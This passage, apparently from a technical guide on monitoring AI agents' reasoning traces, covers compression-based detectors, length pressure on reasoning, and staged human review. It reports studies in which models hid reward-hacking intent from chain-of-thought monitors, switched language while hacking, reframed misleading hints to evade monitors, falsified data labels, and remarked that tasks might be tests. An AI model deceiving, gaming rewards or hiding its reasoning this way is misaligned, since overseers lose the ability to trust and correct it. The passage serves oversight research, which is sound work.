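Work on other monitors provides some evidence for this. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which developers penalised signs of reward hacking in the chain of thought. The models learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. In another study the paper reviews, models trained to use fewer words learned to reward hack while reasoning in Chinese. Such a change of language would also disrupt a compression score.

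Penalising exact loops during training, as ZAYA1-8B's developers did, may still be worthwhile because loops waste compute. But a team that does this needs a second measure it did not use in training, such as whether repeated actions produce new results.

Pressure towards short reasoning has similar effects, even if nobody trains on the ratio. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave full reward to correct answers close in length to the shortest correct one found so far, and half to longer correct answers. Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. When longer correct answers were given no reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% to 43.6%.

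Cutting a trace to a seventh of its length raises the compression ratio even if the model repeats itself as much as before. With the invented regression line used earlier to correct for length, the increase would be about 0.07.

### Shorter reasoning and safety

Accuracy can hold up while other properties get worse. Zeng and colleagues compared models before and after several methods of shortening their reasoning. They tested whether the models refused 400 harmful requests, completed harmful tasks as agents, answered questions in 29 languages, and recognised when a text didn't contain the answer to a question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

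| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is safer) | Multilingual accuracy | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1-Exact: training towards a set length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| TokenSkip: leaving out less important tokens | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
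| Training on preferred short answers | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

L1 made the model less safe by both measures but better at the other two tests, so a single combined score could have hidden the drop in safety. On a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 barely affected refusals but cut recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%.

Refusals fell in 15 of 21 comparisons across all the models and methods in the study. Several of those drops were only a point or two, and the automated judge that counted refusals matched human judgments on about 90% of a sample, so the small drops may not be real.

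It isn't clear that shorter reasoning caused the losses. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra training may overwrite earlier safety training, or that the model has less room to reconsider a harmful request, but they tested neither explanation. Length alone can't explain the losses, because refusals still fell when the instruction to be concise made Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests longer, from 682 tokens to 880 on average.

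The last method in the table did the least harm overall. Zeng and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers in which the shorter one was also the better one. This shortened reasoning on two standard maths sets by 19.3% without reducing accuracy, although traces became slightly longer on the harder AIME problems. On another model, the same training raised refusals from 71.5% to 82.2%. Because the training pairs also favoured high-quality answers, the improvement may have come from the data rather than the shortening method.

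Lewis-Lim and colleagues report more reassuring results for monitoring. They trained three models with three kinds of length pressure and tested 15 combinations. In 11 of them, the chain of thought became a worse guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the model's answers became less consistent. But another model could usually still detect outside influences on an answer. For influence from a user's known opinions, the monitoring score never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when traces were up to 70% shorter.

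Heavily shortening the reasoning did hide some influences on the answers. The researchers added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Under the tightest length limit, the monitoring score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The model often still mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with its own conclusion. That change of framing adds hardly any bytes, so a compressor would be very unlikely to detect it.

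The size of the loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces than on how long they ended up. Olmo3-7B under the tightest limit wrote longer traces than a Qwen3-8B whose traces had been mildly shortened, but it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. So after an update that makes traces much shorter, the team should compare them with the same model's earlier traces, and not just check that they look long enough.

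### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies to only one set-up, so the team should recalibrate it after any change to the model (including further training), the scaffold, how the scaffold summarises the agent's history, or the decoding rule. Each of these can change how repetitive the traces are. For example, a threshold based on the other frontier models that Luo and colleagues tested could flag GPT-6 Astra's normal writing as unusual.

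The team can check the false-alarm rate using only normal runs. If the old threshold flags none of 300 normal runs from the new set-up, the team can be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1%. If it flags 15, the rate is probably near 5% and the team needs to change the threshold. To check the detection rate, the team needs new examples of the bad behaviour, because an update can change what a loop or a lie looks like.

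A change in the rate of bad behaviour also changes the share of flags that are correct, even if the detector is as good as before. In a simulated research task that Apollo Research ran for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. On that task, a detector whose flags were mostly correct for Sol could produce mostly false alarms for Astra. Apollo cautions that Astra's low rate may not hold in real use, because its transcripts often included remarks that the task might be a test.

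### Choosing a response

An automatic stop suits loops because most flags are right and mistakes are easy to undo. In the invented example, it would end 4,500 loops and interrupt 950 normal runs. Saving the agent's state first lets a person or the scaffold resume a run that was only waiting for a server. The stop is safer if it triggers only when the agent's repeated actions also gave the same result each time.

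The same response would be a poor choice for suspected deception because it would interrupt 4,995 normal runs to stop 60 deceptive ones. Flagged runs should go to a stronger monitor first, and then to a person if that monitor also flags them. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that break their instructions, gives an idea of how much a second monitor could help. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. A checker based on fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad runs but wrongly flagged 78% of the others. With 8.1% of runs bad, 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 8.9% of the pattern checker's, which is barely better than picking runs at random.

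Suppose a judge with those rates reviewed the 5,055 deception flags, and its mistakes were unrelated to the compressor's. It would flag about 337 runs, of which 57 (17%) would be deceptive. If it read all 100,000 runs instead, it would catch about 95 deceptive ones but raise nearly 5,600 false alarms, so only 1.7% of its alerts would be right. Screening with a compressor would save a lot of reading but miss about 40% of the deceptive runs. These figures assume a compressor that catches 60% of deceptive runs with a 5% false alarm rate, and there is no evidence that one exists.

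The second monitor must also be able to interpret the traces. Luo and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes failed to give an answer already written in one of Astra's terse traces.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system of this kind. Simple detectors read the model's internal activations at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored models' compute use. Pausing without proof of a breach makes sense there because a real breach could do far more damage than an unnecessary pause.

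A drift flag is usually less urgent. The first step is to check whether someone has changed the model, prompt, scaffold or tools. If a run may include an unauthorised action, the scaffold can hold irreversible actions, such as deletions or payments, until a person approves them.

Whatever the response to a flag, someone should also read a random sample of unflagged runs. In the loop example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five loops, enough to show that the flag misses some. In the deception example, a sample that size would contain a missed case less than half the time, so finding none would prove little. Planted cases are a better test for behaviour that rare. OpenAI uses synthetic cases to check its monitor's highest severity level, which has otherwise produced only false alarms.
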